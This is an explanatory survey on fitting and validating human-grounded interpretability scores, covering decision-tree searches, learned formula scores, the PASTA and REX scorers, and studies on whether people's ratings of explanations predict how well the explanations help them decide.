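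How useful each test is to the search depends on how similarity is defined. Lage and colleagues treat two trees as similar if they rely on the same features to the same degree. A reviewer objected that models can be close in this sense and still differ in how easy they are to read. For example, a linear model with three large weights is numerically close to one with the same three weights plus fifty tiny ones, but the second is much longer. If similar models don't take people similar amounts of time, testing one gives the search little information about the other.

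### Simulations without people

Before running the search with human scores, Lage and colleagues simulated it with a proxy in their place. They used four proxies: the number of nodes, the number of features in the model, the average path length, and the average number of different features on a path. For some pairs of proxies, the best model under one ranked far down the list under the other, so a developer who optimised the wrong proxy could easily miss the best model.

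Computing the right proxy on only a few dozen inputs, about as many as people could work through, identified good models more reliably than computing a wrong proxy on 1,000 inputs. This held for every dataset, although the neural networks, which were trained on forest cover data, needed larger samples than the decision trees.

The simulations are more favourable to small samples than a test with people would be, because they include the variation between inputs but not the variation between people, which would make up most of *s* in a real study. The trees were also a weak test for two of the four proxies, since a tree has the same number of nodes and features for every input. The results suggest that a few questions about each model can be enough, but do not show how many people have to answer them.

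In another simulation, the search found better models with ten evaluations per run than ten random picks did. This held for all four proxies on the mushroom, census and forest data, again without noise from raters.

### Ten rounds with machine learning researchers

For the human runs, Lage and colleagues recruited machine learning graduate students and postdocs. In each round, the whole group answered eight questions about one tree, and their response times determined the next tree. After ten rounds, they answered questions about two comparison trees, one chosen for short paths and the other for few features. Each mushroom tree received about 72 answers, and each census tree about 56.

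Response times fell as the search went on. Without access to any proxy, the search settled on trees that were simplest by node count and path length (mushrooms) or by feature count (census). Practice could explain some of the drop in response times, since everyone saw the trees in the same order. Lage and colleagues checked this by having one person take the same quiz ten times. That person became about two seconds faster, a small change compared with the differences between trees. But one person is limited evidence, and practice may also have shortened response times for the comparison trees, which came last.

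By the end, people were about as fast with the trees from the search as with the comparison trees. A reviewer of Lage and colleagues' paper considered this its main weakness and asked, "What, then, do we get out of human-optimization?" One possible answer is that it protects against choosing the wrong proxy. A developer who had used node count for both datasets might have chosen well for mushrooms and badly for the census. But the runs were too small to establish that the two datasets need different proxies.

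The reviewer also suggested a more direct test, in which people try models with different proxy scores. If the developer only wants to know which of four proxies to trust, testing the best tree under each would take four rounds of questions instead of ten. An open search, however, could discover a readable tree that no known proxy would favour. The reviewer hoped for such a result, but the 2018 runs did not produce one.

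Lage and colleagues originally planned to use Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In a pilot, 33 people answered questions about a tree with medium-length paths and 24 others answered questions about a tree with long paths. The mean times were 31.6 and 30.9 seconds, with standard errors of about 3.0 and 2.3 seconds, so the pilot showed no clear difference between the trees. A full search with groups of this size would have cost around $1,000, and they decided that people varied too much to make it worthwhile.

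The standard errors imply that individual people's average times had a standard deviation of roughly 11 to 17 seconds. If the trees' true times had a standard deviation of about 5 seconds, this would be close to the earlier illustration with *s* = 9*t*, with each person's average over the whole quiz counting as one "answer". It would then take about 39 people per tree to beat a proxy with a correlation of 0.9, but only four to beat one with a correlation of 0.5. So the pilot's groups may have been large enough to improve on a poor proxy, even though they were too small to separate two particular trees.

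The researchers' answers were less noisy because the same people judged every tree. Someone who reads slowly is slow on every tree, so the slowness largely cancels out when the trees are compared. Using the same people throughout was impractical on Mechanical Turk because it would have been hard to bring them back each time the search chose a new tree.

### Using the proxy to save answers

A developer who has some human answers can still use the proxy. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, combine the two to compare translation systems. Applied to two decision trees, their method would have people answer a few questions about both trees, while a program computes the proxy for those questions and for many others. The estimated difference between the trees is

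human difference + λ × (proxy difference on the other questions − proxy difference on the questions people answered).

Each difference is an average over questions, and λ is a weight chosen to make the estimate vary as little as possible. If people happened to get questions that favoured one tree, the term in brackets corrects for it. For any fixed λ, this term averages to zero over repeated samples, so even a badly biased proxy does not bias the estimate.

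Gao and colleagues tested the method on six sets of translation data. When they used a language model's scores alone, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. When they added human scores, the rate was close to 95%, and the intervals were narrower than with human scores alone. The share of human answers saved is roughly the squared correlation between the human and proxy differences across questions. A correlation of 0.5 saves about 25% of the answers, and a correlation of 0.9 saves about 81%.

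Savings can be much smaller in practice. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, applied a similar method to summaries and answers to questions, and reduced the cost by only 7 to 13%. The automatic metrics tracked human judgments poorly, and the judgments were noisy. For most of their rating questions, the variance from raters was about as large as the variance in true quality between outputs. When the two are equal, even a metric that tracks true quality perfectly can save at most half the judgments.

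The method saves nothing unless the proxy also varies from question to question. A tree's node count is the same for every question, so the term in brackets would always be zero. Path length is more promising because it can differ between inputs, and people probably take longer to follow longer paths.

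## How is a score fitted to people's answers?

Suppose the developer with 500 decision trees has timed people on 20 of them and wants to predict the times for the other 480. There are four things to choose:

- The representation is the list of numbers that stands for each tree, such as its node count, feature count and path length.
- The target is the human answer that the score has to predict, here the mean response time.
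- The function turns the representation into a prediction. It may be a weighted sum or a neural network.
- The loss measures how bad the predictions are. Fitting the function means finding the weights that make the loss as small as possible.

A common loss is squared error. If people took 12 seconds on one tree and 23 on another, and the function predicts 14 and 20, the loss is 2² + 3² = 13. A loss that only penalises pairs in the wrong order would be zero, because the function predicts a longer time for the slower tree. That loss is enough for picking the quickest tree, but not for promising that staff can process a case within 15 seconds.

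The score depends only on the counts used to represent a tree, so two trees with the same counts always get the same score, even if one uses features that are harder to understand. Collecting more answers or choosing a better function can't fix this.

### Choices between two explanations

Raters often pick the better of two explanations, which gives the developer no number to predict. The usual solution is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each explanation a score *s* and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

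P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*s*(A) − *s*(B)))).

For example:

- If *s*(A) = 2 and *s*(B) = 1, the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 0.73.
- If *s*(A) = 4 and *s*(B) = 1, the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−3)) ≈ 0.95.

The loss for each choice is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the option the rater picked. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the loss is 0.31 when the rater picks A and 1.31 when the rater picks B. Christiano and colleagues used this loss to fit their reward function to choices between video clips. They also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which limits how much one careless click can distort the scores.

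The score *s* has to be a function of the representation, such as a weighted sum of a tree's counts, so that it can be computed for explanations nobody has compared. The model also assumes that one number per explanation is enough. If 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, the model has to predict that 88% prefer A to C, and a developer can check this against people's answers. Adding ten to every score doesn't change the model's predictions, because they depend only on differences between scores, so people's choices can show which of two trees is easier but not whether either is easy enough to use.

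In *An Analysis of the Ingredients for Learning Interpretable Symbolic Regression Models*, Nadizar, Rovito and colleagues (2024) study a system in which a network learns one user's taste from choices between pairs of formulas. They tested several ways of representing formulas on simulated users and found that a more detailed representation can express more ideas of what makes a formula readable, but the network needs more answers to learn from it. People give few answers, so a less detailed one may work better in practice.

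### A score for mathematical formulas

In *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues fitted a score for mathematical formulas that predict a quantity from data, such as the price of a house from its size and location. A program generated 1,000 random formulas from variables, constants, arithmetic, powers, square roots, sines and cosines. Each of 334 respondents answered eight multiple-choice questions about the formulas, giving 2,672 answers.

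Half the questions tested simulatability. In one, respondents saw the formula (5*x*₁ + 1) / cos(*x*₂ − 3.14) and chose which of four numbers was closest to its output when *x*₁ is 8 and *x*₂ is 6.28 (the output is −41). The other half tested what Lipton calls decomposability, or whether a reader can make sense of a model part by part. In one of these, respondents chose how 5 times the square root of sin(*x* − 3.14) behaves as *x* goes from −1 to 1. The correct answer is that it is bounded but not always defined, since a positive *x* in this range would require the square root of a negative number. Respondents also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4.

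The researchers emailed the survey to students and staff at their own institutes and posted it on Reddit and Twitter. The respondents were probably more comfortable with mathematics than most people.

With fewer than three answers per formula on average, Virgolin and colleagues could not measure each formula separately. They described every formula by four counts and merged all the answers about formulas with the same counts. After they dropped groups with fewer than ten answers, 73 data points remained. The target for each was

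share of correct answers × mean confidence,

with confidence rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If 80% of the answers about a group were correct and the mean confidence was 0.75, the target would be 0.60, or 60 on a scale of 100.

The mean confidence in this target includes people who answered wrongly. If two groups of formulas differ only in how sure people were of their wrong answers, the target is higher for the group where they were surer. Oddly, a formula that misleads people without their noticing therefore counts as more interpretable than one that makes them hesitate.

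The fitted score is

79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × nested non-arithmetic operations.

Size is the total number of variables, constants and operations in a formula. Non-arithmetic operations, such as sine and cosine, are nested when one directly contains another. The table shows how the score is calculated for two short formulas.

| Formula | Size | Operations | Non-arithmetic | Nested | Score |
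|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sin(*x*) + *y* | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 79.1 − 0.8 − 1.0 − 3.4 = 73.9 |
| sin(cos(*x*)) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 79.1 − 0.6 − 1.0 − 6.8 − 4.5 = 66.2 |

A developer who only minimised size would have chosen the second formula, which is shorter but scores 7.7 points worse. In the table, a cosine inside a sine counts as one nesting, which fits the paper's phrase "consecutive compositions". Counting the length of the chain instead (one for a lone sine, two for a cosine inside a sine) would lower both scores by 4.5 points and leave the gap unchanged.

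Under these weights, adding "+ *z*" to a formula lowers the score by 0.9 points, while putting sin(*x*) inside a cosine lowers it by 8.6. The separate weights for size and number of operations are less informative. In a formula that only adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides, the size is always one more than twice the number of operations, so such formulas can't show whether size or the number of operations makes reading harder.

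An older experiment, described in *Visual and semantic interpretability of projections of high dimensional data for classification* (2012), supports the penalty for nesting. Participants wrote down mathematical expressions with a tablet pen and rated how difficult they were. A regression on the structure of the expressions showed that people rated longer and nested ones as more difficult. They found nearly all expressions up to a size of seven easy.

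To test the fit, Virgolin and colleagues left out one data point at a time, fitted the weights to the other 72, and predicted the missing one. The predictions had an R² of about 0.55, meaning they explained about 55% of the variance in the targets. The mean absolute error was 26%, which is larger than the gap between the two formulas in the table, so the score could easily rank two similar formulas in the wrong order.

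### What a search with the score produced

Virgolin and colleagues then used the score in genetic programming, a search that keeps a population of candidate formulas, recombines and alters them at random, and carries the better ones into the next round. The search aimed for a low prediction error and a high interpretability score. Each run produced a set of formulas, none of which was better than another on both goals. For comparison, they ran the same search with small formula size in place of the interpretability score. They ran each version 50 times on each of 13 problems, five artificial and eight real, such as predicting house prices or the energy needed to heat a building.

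Near the accurate end of the trade-offs, the search with the learned score found formulas with significantly lower error on new data than the search that minimised size in nine of the 13 problems. There was no significant difference in the other four. Halfway along the trade-offs, the results were more mixed, and the search that minimised size did better on a problem about sailing yachts.

Part of the advantage probably comes from longer formulas, which can fit the data more closely. The learned score penalizes ordinary arithmetic only slightly, so the search can keep these formulas. In the two problems about heating and cooling buildings, the formulas were about twice as long at one of the points compared. The researchers instead suggest that a score with four ingredients lets a greater variety of formulas survive each round.

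Neither reason has much to do with whether people can read the results, which no outside readers judged. The researchers themselves looked at examples from three of the problems and found them at least as easy to interpret as the formulas from the other search. They also concede that size is a simplistic measure to compare against.

In *A Comparison of Structural Complexity Metrics for Explainable Genetic Programming*, Brotto Rebuli, Giacobini and colleagues (2023) compared the learned score with a stronger alternative, the four counts it combines. One of their searches used the score as its second goal. Another used the four counts as separate goals, without any weights from the survey. They then picked the most interpretable formulas for each of six datasets. The search with separate counts produced a winner on four datasets, and the search with the learned score produced none. These picks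 were again the researchers' own judgments, which also took into account the formulas' accuracy and the features they used. The researchers could not tell whether the score did worse because of its weights or because combining the counts into one number hurt the search.

On the heating data, the best formula from the search with the learned score contained no features of the building, so it predicted the same energy use for every building. This can happen because a lone constant scores 78.9, the highest score any formula can get.

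### A score for image explanations

Saliency maps have no such counts. In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) collected far more answers and used a representation that was not designed by hand. They call both the dataset and the scorer PASTA.

The dataset starts from 1,000 images of indoor scenes, objects, animals, cars and monuments. The researchers applied 20 explanation methods to several image classifiers, producing 46 method-classifier pairs. Fourteen of the methods produce saliency maps, and six produce weighted lists of concepts such as "wheel" or "muzzle". For each image, annotators rated about 21 explanations on six questions, using a scale from 1 to 5. Five people rated each explanation, for a total of 633,000 ratings.

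Only 24 people did this work, all in India and aged 19 to 37. They were trained in the explanation methods and met weekly to clear up confusion. The totals imply each person rated about 4,400 explanations, but the paper also gives each person's task as 147.

The scorer uses a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together. This model turns a picture or a sentence into an embedding, a long list of numbers that reflects its content. For a saliency map, the picture is the original image with the heatmap drawn over it. For a concept-based explanation, a program writes the 15 most important concepts as text. Because both kinds of explanation become embeddings, one scorer can rate them on the same scale. A small network with two hidden layers then predicts the rating from the embedding and the predicted class.

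The scorer is trained to predict the most common of an explanation's five ratings. If annotators gave an explanation 1, 1, 3, 4 and 5, the target is 1, even though the mean is 2.8. Kazmierczak and colleagues chose this target because annotators often disagreed. When they tried the mean instead, the scorer's predictions matched it slightly better than they had matched the most common rating.

The loss has three parts:

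loss = direction loss + 0.001 × squared error + 0.01 × ranking loss.

The direction loss is one minus the cosine similarity between the list of predictions and the list of ratings. It is zero whenever the two lists are proportional, so it would not penalise predictions of 2 and 4 for ratings of 1 and 2. The squared error corrects the scale. The ranking loss looks at pairs of explanations and averages

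max(0, −(difference in predictions) × (difference in ratings)).

If annotators rated two maps 4 and 2 but the network predicted 2.5 and 3, the penalty would be 0.5 × 2 = 1. If the predictions were in the right order, the penalty would be zero.

To test the scorer, the researchers kept the images and pairings in the test data out of the training data. The same explanation method could still appear in both, applied to different classifiers. The table gives the rank correlation between the predictions and the most common ratings, which is 1 if both rank the explanations in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. It also gives the correlation for a single annotator, and the lowest and highest average ratings among the 46 pairings.

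| Question | Scorer | One annotator | Average ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it how I would explain the predicted class? | 0.50 | 0.84 | 2.0 to 3.5 |
| Can the explanation be trusted? | 0.49 | 0.84 | 2.0 to 3.5 |
| Is it easy to understand? | 0.25 | 0.72 | 2.9 to 3.9 |
| Could people of any background understand it? | 0.22 | 0.74 | 2.9 to 3.8 |
| How much did it change after a light change to the image? | 0.21 | 0.85 | 1.7 to 3.9 |
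| How much did it change after a strong change to the image? | 0.20 | 0.79 | 3.8 to 4.8 |

The annotators' figures are too high to use as a noise ceiling, because each annotator's own rating helps determine the most common one. But the scorer clearly falls far short of people, even on its best question.

The fitted score does better than computed proxies, though. Kazmierczak and colleagues compared several proxies with people's answers to the first question. Measures of faithfulness had correlations between −0.05 and 0.11 with the ratings. Sparsity had a correlation of −0.13, so annotators slightly preferred maps that spread over more of the image. The best proxy was a map's sensitivity to noise in the image, at −0.33, so people tended to rate unstable maps lower.

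### Why some questions are harder to learn

The correlation is only half as high for the question closest to everyday interpretability, whether an explanation is easy to understand, as for the first question. Kazmierczak and colleagues consider this question more subjective and point out that annotators agreed less about it. When five people disagree, the most common answer depends heavily on which five rated the explanation, which no scorer can predict.

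The ratings for ease of understanding also varied less. The average ratings of the 46 pairings spanned only one point, compared with 1.5 points on the first question. When most explanations get similar ratings, a small prediction error can put them in the wrong order. But the scorer's squared error was lower for ease (0.84) than for the first question (0.99), because predictions near the average are rarely far off when ratings vary little. A developer who looked only at squared error would conclude that the scorer had learned to predict ease better.

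The researchers give similar reasons for the two questions about changed images, and add the uncertainty that the changes introduce. These reasons fit the strong changes, where nearly all the ratings were high, but not the light changes, where annotators agreed closely and the averages covered more than two points. For the light changes, the representation may be the problem. Annotators compared the explanations for the original and the changed image, but the scorer, as the paper describes it, receives only one explanation. If so, it has to predict how much an explanation changed without the changed explanation as input.

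The questions also measure different things. On average, annotators rated explanations 3.46 for ease of understanding but only 2.83 for matching how they would explain the class themselves. For example, a heatmap that highlights a dog when the classifier has predicted "cat" is easy to understand, but few people would give it as their own explanation. The question about matching people's own explanations therefore measures plausibility, and a scorer that does well on it may not identify which explanations people could use.

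### Withholding a poor explanation

A system can also use a score to decide whether to show an explanation. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) argue that a model should hold back its prediction and pass the case to a person if it can't explain the prediction satisfactorily. Their system, REX, computes a score for each explanation and withholds the output if the score falls below a threshold. A hospital could set the threshold so that its staff get no more cases than they have time to handle.

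The target in REX is either "high quality" or "low quality". Choices between pairs of explanations would not be enough to fit its score, since both explanations in a pair could be poor. REX represents each explanation by its feature attribution and two computed measures, faithfulness and stability (how little the explanation varies when the method runs again). The function is a support vector machine, a standard method for separating two classes.

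REX can also make extra training examples from each person's ratings. Raters may flag individual features whose numbers look wrong to them. If they rate an explanation as good despite a flagged number, that number probably didn't matter much, so a program varies it slightly and keeps the label "high quality". For a poor explanation, the program varies the numbers that nobody flagged and keeps the label "low quality".

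Stradiotti and colleagues tested REX on a model that estimates the chance of a goal from a shot in football. People who knew the sport saw the positions of the players, the model's estimate, and arrows showing how much each feature raised or lowered it. They rated their agreement with the explanation from 1 to 5. Five people rated each of the 1,050 explanations, and an average below 3 counted as low quality.

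The researchers measured success as the probability that a randomly chosen good explanation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen poor one, where guessing gives 0.5. REX reached 0.64. A version of the PASTA scorer reached 0.53, but this was a weak test of PASTA, because they had to remove its embeddings to apply it to data without images. The model's confidence in its own prediction reached only 0.46, so it did not help predict whether people would accept the model's explanations.

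REX did much better on five other datasets, scoring between 0.67 and 0.99, but those tests involved no people. Instead, a program labelled an explanation as good if it was faithful, stable and consistent with a list of relevant features. REX receives faithfulness and stability as inputs, so it already had some of the information used to decide the labels. The result with real raters is more informative, although the researchers made that task easier too, by removing explanations on which raters disagreed.

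### Predicting satisfaction from other ratings

Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, report a much closer fit. Their data come from 206 people who rated 30 counterfactual explanations, of whom 196 passed the quality checks. One explanation tells a 31-year-old woman with a high-school education that she would need a bachelor's degree to earn an above-average salary. People rated their overall satisfaction with each explanation and seven more specific qualities. The fitted function is

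satisfaction = 0.18 + 0.36 × feasibility + 0.36 × trust + 0.17 × completeness + 0.08 × complexity + 0.07 × consistency + 0.02 × fairness − 0.07 × understandability.

Feasibility is whether a person could realistically make the suggested change, and trust is the belief that the change would bring the promised result. The researchers also fitted the function to 24 explanations at a time and tested it on the other six, where it explained about 72% of the variance in satisfaction. A single decision tree did slightly better than the weighted sum when the test included explanations used to fit the tree, but it explained 55% of the variance on new ones.

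These figures are not comparable with those for PASTA or for mathematical formulas, because the inputs here are human ratings. Someone who wants to predict satisfaction with a new explanation must first ask people how feasible, trustworthy and complete it is, and could ask how satisfied they are in the same questionnaire. The function is useful for finding out what satisfaction depends on, but it still needs human raters.

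The inputs and the target also come from the same person at the same time. Someone who rates generously will give high marks for both feasibility and satisfaction, which improves the fit for reasons unrelated to the explanation. The team's earlier paper on the questionnaire, *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), found that almost all the qualities were correlated and suggests that people grade an explanation as a whole. The seven ratings may therefore partly reflect a single general impression.

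This makes the weights hard to interpret. Understandability went up with satisfaction when the researchers looked at it alone, and its weight turns negative only when the overlapping ratings are in the same sum. Taken literally, that negative weight would mean that people are less satisfied with explanations they understand better. Complexity is a different problem because its best rating is in the middle. Its scale runs from −2 for "too simple" to 2 for "too complex", and satisfied people mostly gave ratings near 0, but a weighted sum can only rise or fall steadily as a rating increases.

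### A readable formula or a neural scorer

A person can work out the score for mathematical formulas on paper from four counts. It has only five numbers to learn, so it could be fitted to 73 data points. However, it treats a sine and a logarithm as equally hard, ignores how many different variables a formula contains, and can't score anything that isn't a formula. A neural scorer like PASTA can handle heatmaps and lists of concepts together, without anyone having to decide in advance which properties matter, but it requires a very large number of ratings and doesn't explain why a score is low.

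Their accuracy is hard to compare because PASTA predicts a noisier target. An R² of 0.55 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.74, compared with PASTA's 0.50. Each of the 73 data points behind that R² averages at least ten answers, often about several formulas, and averaging removes much of the disagreement between people. PASTA predicts the most common of five ratings for a single explanation.

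Most of the useful information in PASTA seems to be in the embeddings, so the neural network may not be its main strength. When Kazmierczak and colleagues replaced the network with a support vector machine, they got the same rank correlation on the first question, 0.50. Two versions of a simple weighted sum reached 0.44 and 0.45. Using a weighted sum would not make the score readable, however, because the individual numbers in an embedding have no meaning that a person could look up.

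A score that people can read is most useful when a search will use it. Anyone can see from the formula that a constant gets the highest score, and can exclude constants before the search begins. With a neural scorer, a developer learns what kinds of output score highly only from the results. For example, when Kazmierczak and colleagues used PASTA to steer an explanation method, they noticed that PASTA gave higher scores to large heatmaps.

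## Should people be asked what they prefer or tested on what an explanation helps them do?

A learned score predicts the kind of answer its developer collected. PASTA predicts ratings, so a developer who uses it to tune an explanation method will get heatmaps that people rate highly, whether or not the heatmaps help them. The table shows five kinds of feedback a developer could collect about the two income trees.

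| Feedback | What people do | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Say how easy one tree is to understand, from 1 to 5 | Opinion of one explanation | Whether they can use the tree |
| Pairwise choice | Pick the tree they find easier | Which explanation people favour | Whether either tree is good enough |
| Response time | Work out a prediction while a researcher times them | Effort | Quick mistakes |
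| Predicting the output | Say what the tree will predict for a new person | Simulatability | Whether they would study the tree closely in their own work |
| Decision | Decide which of the tree's predictions to overrule | Help with a real task | Whether they understand the tree |

Ratings and choices take seconds. Researchers can record response times during any task without extra work, but the task itself takes longer. A prediction test often needs a practice phase too, although the developer can produce as many test cases as necessary by running the model. For a decision test, somebody has to know the right answer to each case, such as what the person in the census record earned. In medicine, that answer may not be known for years, and only doctors can take the test.

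The cheap kinds of feedback would be enough if they favoured the same explanations as the expensive ones. Several studies have collected both.

### Ratings that did not predict performance

Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods on two models. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted income from census records, as the two income trees did. Thirty-two undergraduates took 39 tests and gave 2,166 responses. In the forward test, they predicted a model's outputs for new inputs before and after seeing explanations of 16 other examples. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input with the model's output and predicted the output for an altered version of that input, first without an explanation and then with one.

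Most of the methods had no clear effect. LIME raised accuracy on the census data by about 11 percentage points. A method that compares each input with a similar known case raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by about 10 points.

The students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" On the census data, an explanation that combined four methods got the second-highest average rating (5.1, against 5.4 for LIME) but raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. In the counterfactual test, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points for film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 points for census records.

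Both ranges include zero, so the ratings may have had no connection with accuracy. But Hase and Bansal point out that they have not shown that there is no connection. The study was too small to rule out a difference in accuracy of five points per rating step, which would add up to about 30 points between the lowest and highest ratings and make ratings very useful.

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) found a clearer conflict. They simulated an AI that judged from photographs whether fat made up more than a certain share of a meal's nutrients. One kind of explanation showed four meals the AI considered similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised. Each person saw 12 meals with each kind of explanation, and the AI was wrong about 6 of the 24.

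In the first experiment, 183 people did the "proxy task" of the title, which was to predict the AI's decisions. They were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation. When asked which AI they would rather use to judge the fat content of food, 62% chose the one that showed similar meals.

In the second experiment, people made their own decisions about the fat content, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation. This time 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients. But when the recommendation was wrong, people gave the right answer 48% of the time if they saw ingredients and 63% of the time if they saw similar meals. When the recommendation was right, they did about equally well with the two kinds of explanation (81% and 78%). A score fitted to these people's preferences would favour the explanation with which they caught fewer of the AI's errors. Buçinca and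 colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

They suspect the difference comes from effort. People who have to predict an AI's decision must study the explanation, while people who have their own decision to make can skip it and follow the recommendation. In the first experiment, 61% said the ingredient lists took more thought. As a further check, 11 people did the decision task while thinking aloud, which probably made them pay more attention, and eight preferred the similar meals, as in the first experiment. This is weak evidence because the group was small and mostly graduate students. If they are right about effort, the same applies to the response times that Lage and colleagues collected, since those participants had to read the tree to answer.

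People may also be satisfied with explanations that contain nothing useful. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked 189 people to choose the best age for someone to start claiming a US Social Security pension. Everyone practised on ten scenarios and saw the best answer after each. One group of 63 also got useful explanations, another got explanations that only repeated known facts, and a third got none. In a test without explanations, the first group made smaller errors than the second, but the two groups were equally satisfied with their explanations. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) also found that useful explanations raised people's scores without changing their survey answers.

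### Choosing the aid that looks better

Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, tested whether people can tell which of two step-by-step plans will help them more in answering maths and trivia questions. A plan is not an explanation of a model, but developers often collect the same kind of pairwise choice for both. Language models wrote two plans for each of 300 questions. People chose the plan they thought would help them answer more quickly or accurately, then used one that the researchers assigned at random. The 126 participants made 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to answer.

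To measure how much a plan helped, the researchers combined accuracy and time in a model from educational testing, called item response theory. Each person has a skill θ, and each question with its plan has a difficulty β. In simplified form, the probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(θ − β))),

where γ sets how sharply success depends on skill. If γ = 1, a person with skill 1 answers correctly 73% of the time when the difficulty is 0 and 50% of the time when it is 1. The model also expects higher difficulty to mean longer times, but it counts the time only when the answer is correct. A plan therefore gains nothing from quick mistakes, which was the flaw that a reviewer found in the response-time score of Lage and colleagues. The model also avoids crediting a plan for having had skilled users.

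People's preferences identified the more helpful plan less than 63% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The reward models that Balepur and colleagues tested did no better. Part of the shortfall must be noise, because each plan had only about seven attempts, so even a perfect judge would sometimes disagree with the measured result. Personal taste doesn't seem to explain it, since people did about as well with the plans they had rejected as with the ones they had chosen. People also tended to prefer shorter plans, even though these weren't more helpful.

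### Where ratings and performance agree

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) report a case in which ratings and accuracy favoured the same explanations. Eighty students answered ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. They all saw an AI's answer to each question, and six of the ten answers were right. Three of the four groups also saw something else. The table shows their accuracy and average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5.

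| Shown with the AI's answer | Accuracy | Understanding | Clarity | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation by a language model | 72.5% | 4.40 | 4.40 | 4.45 |
| Explanation by a human expert | 55.5% | 3.85 | 3.70 | 3.80 |
| Probability of each answer | 47.0% | 3.26 | 3.74 | 4.00 |
| Nothing | 48.5% | – | – | – |

The language model's explanations came first on every measure. They also helped most when the AI was wrong, with students finding the right answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer. Ratings and performance agreed less for the other two formats. Students rated the probabilities slightly higher for clarity and trust than the expert's explanations, but did worse with the probabilities. With only three rated formats, the same one would come first on both accuracy and a given rating a third of the time by chance.

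The agreement did not hold for visual puzzles, which Cohen and colleagues tested in the same paper. Twenty-seven students answered each puzzle, then could change their answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after the AI's answer and was 49% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation. Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems better, but the AI models and the quality of the explanations also differed between the two tasks, so the studies can't isolate the cause.

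Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, varied how correct the explanations were. Two hundred people looked at line charts that a simulated AI had labelled A or B. A highlighted region supposedly showed which part of the chart determined the label. Depending on the group, 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighting was in the right place. People practised on 20 charts with feedback, then predicted the AI's labels for 20 more.

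With fully correct highlighting, people were right 69% of the time on average, and their ratings of the explanations correlated with their accuracy at 0.28 to 0.43. In the other groups, most of these correlations were close to zero. Accuracy fell to 54% in the 70% group and 53% in the 55% group, hardly better than guessing, but about four in ten people in these groups said they understood how the AI worked.

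So ratings may be informative when an explanation is correct and people can tell whether it is helping them. LSAT explanations fit this account fairly well, because a reader can check each step of an argument against the question. Readers of a misplaced highlight have nothing to check it against. The ingredient lists in the study by Buçinca and colleagues fit the account less well, since people could have compared them with the photograph. Being able to check an explanation may not be enough if people don't make the effort. The size of the benefit may also matter. The best LSAT explanations raised accuracy by 24 points over the AI's answer alone, which is easier to notice than the small effects in most of Hase and Bansal's tests.

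A developer can't assume that people's ratings of a new explanation method will match how well it helps them perform a task. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), people used explanations to work out the goal of an agent trained by reinforcement learning. With one explanation method, more confident people were more accurate, but with another they were less accurate. A score fitted to confidence would therefore be wrong about the second method. It is safer to test performance on a sample of explanations first, and to rely on ratings for the rest only if they agree with the test results.

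Prediction tests can overstate understanding too. In the group with fully correct highlighting, 23 people correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 labels. Only 12 of them could name the rule the AI used, while nine described a wrong rule and two reported no pattern. Some may have learned the rule but been unable to put it into words, but others may have succeeded with a different rule that would fail on other charts.

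### How much an explanation is worth

If an explanation is meant to improve decisions, we can measure its value by how much better people decide with it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) uses decision theory to do this. A researcher specifies the possible actions, the possible states of the world and their probabilities, and a payoff for each combination of action and state. The explanation's value to its users is the increase in their average payoff when they have it.

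One of their examples is a doctor deciding whether to do a biopsy. The payoff is 1 for a biopsy on a patient who has the disease, 0 for a biopsy on a patient who doesn't, and 0.5 for no biopsy. The other numbers are invented. Suppose half of the patients have a pattern on their scans that means a 70% chance of disease, and the other half have a 10% chance. Without an explanation, doctors do a biopsy on 60% of the patients with the pattern and 20% of those without it. An explanation that draws attention to the pattern changes these rates to 80% and 10%.

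For patients with the pattern, the average payoff without an explanation is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.62. The table gives the other results.

| Decision-maker | Patients with pattern | Patients without pattern | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who never does a biopsy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Doctors without the explanation | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Doctors with the explanation | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
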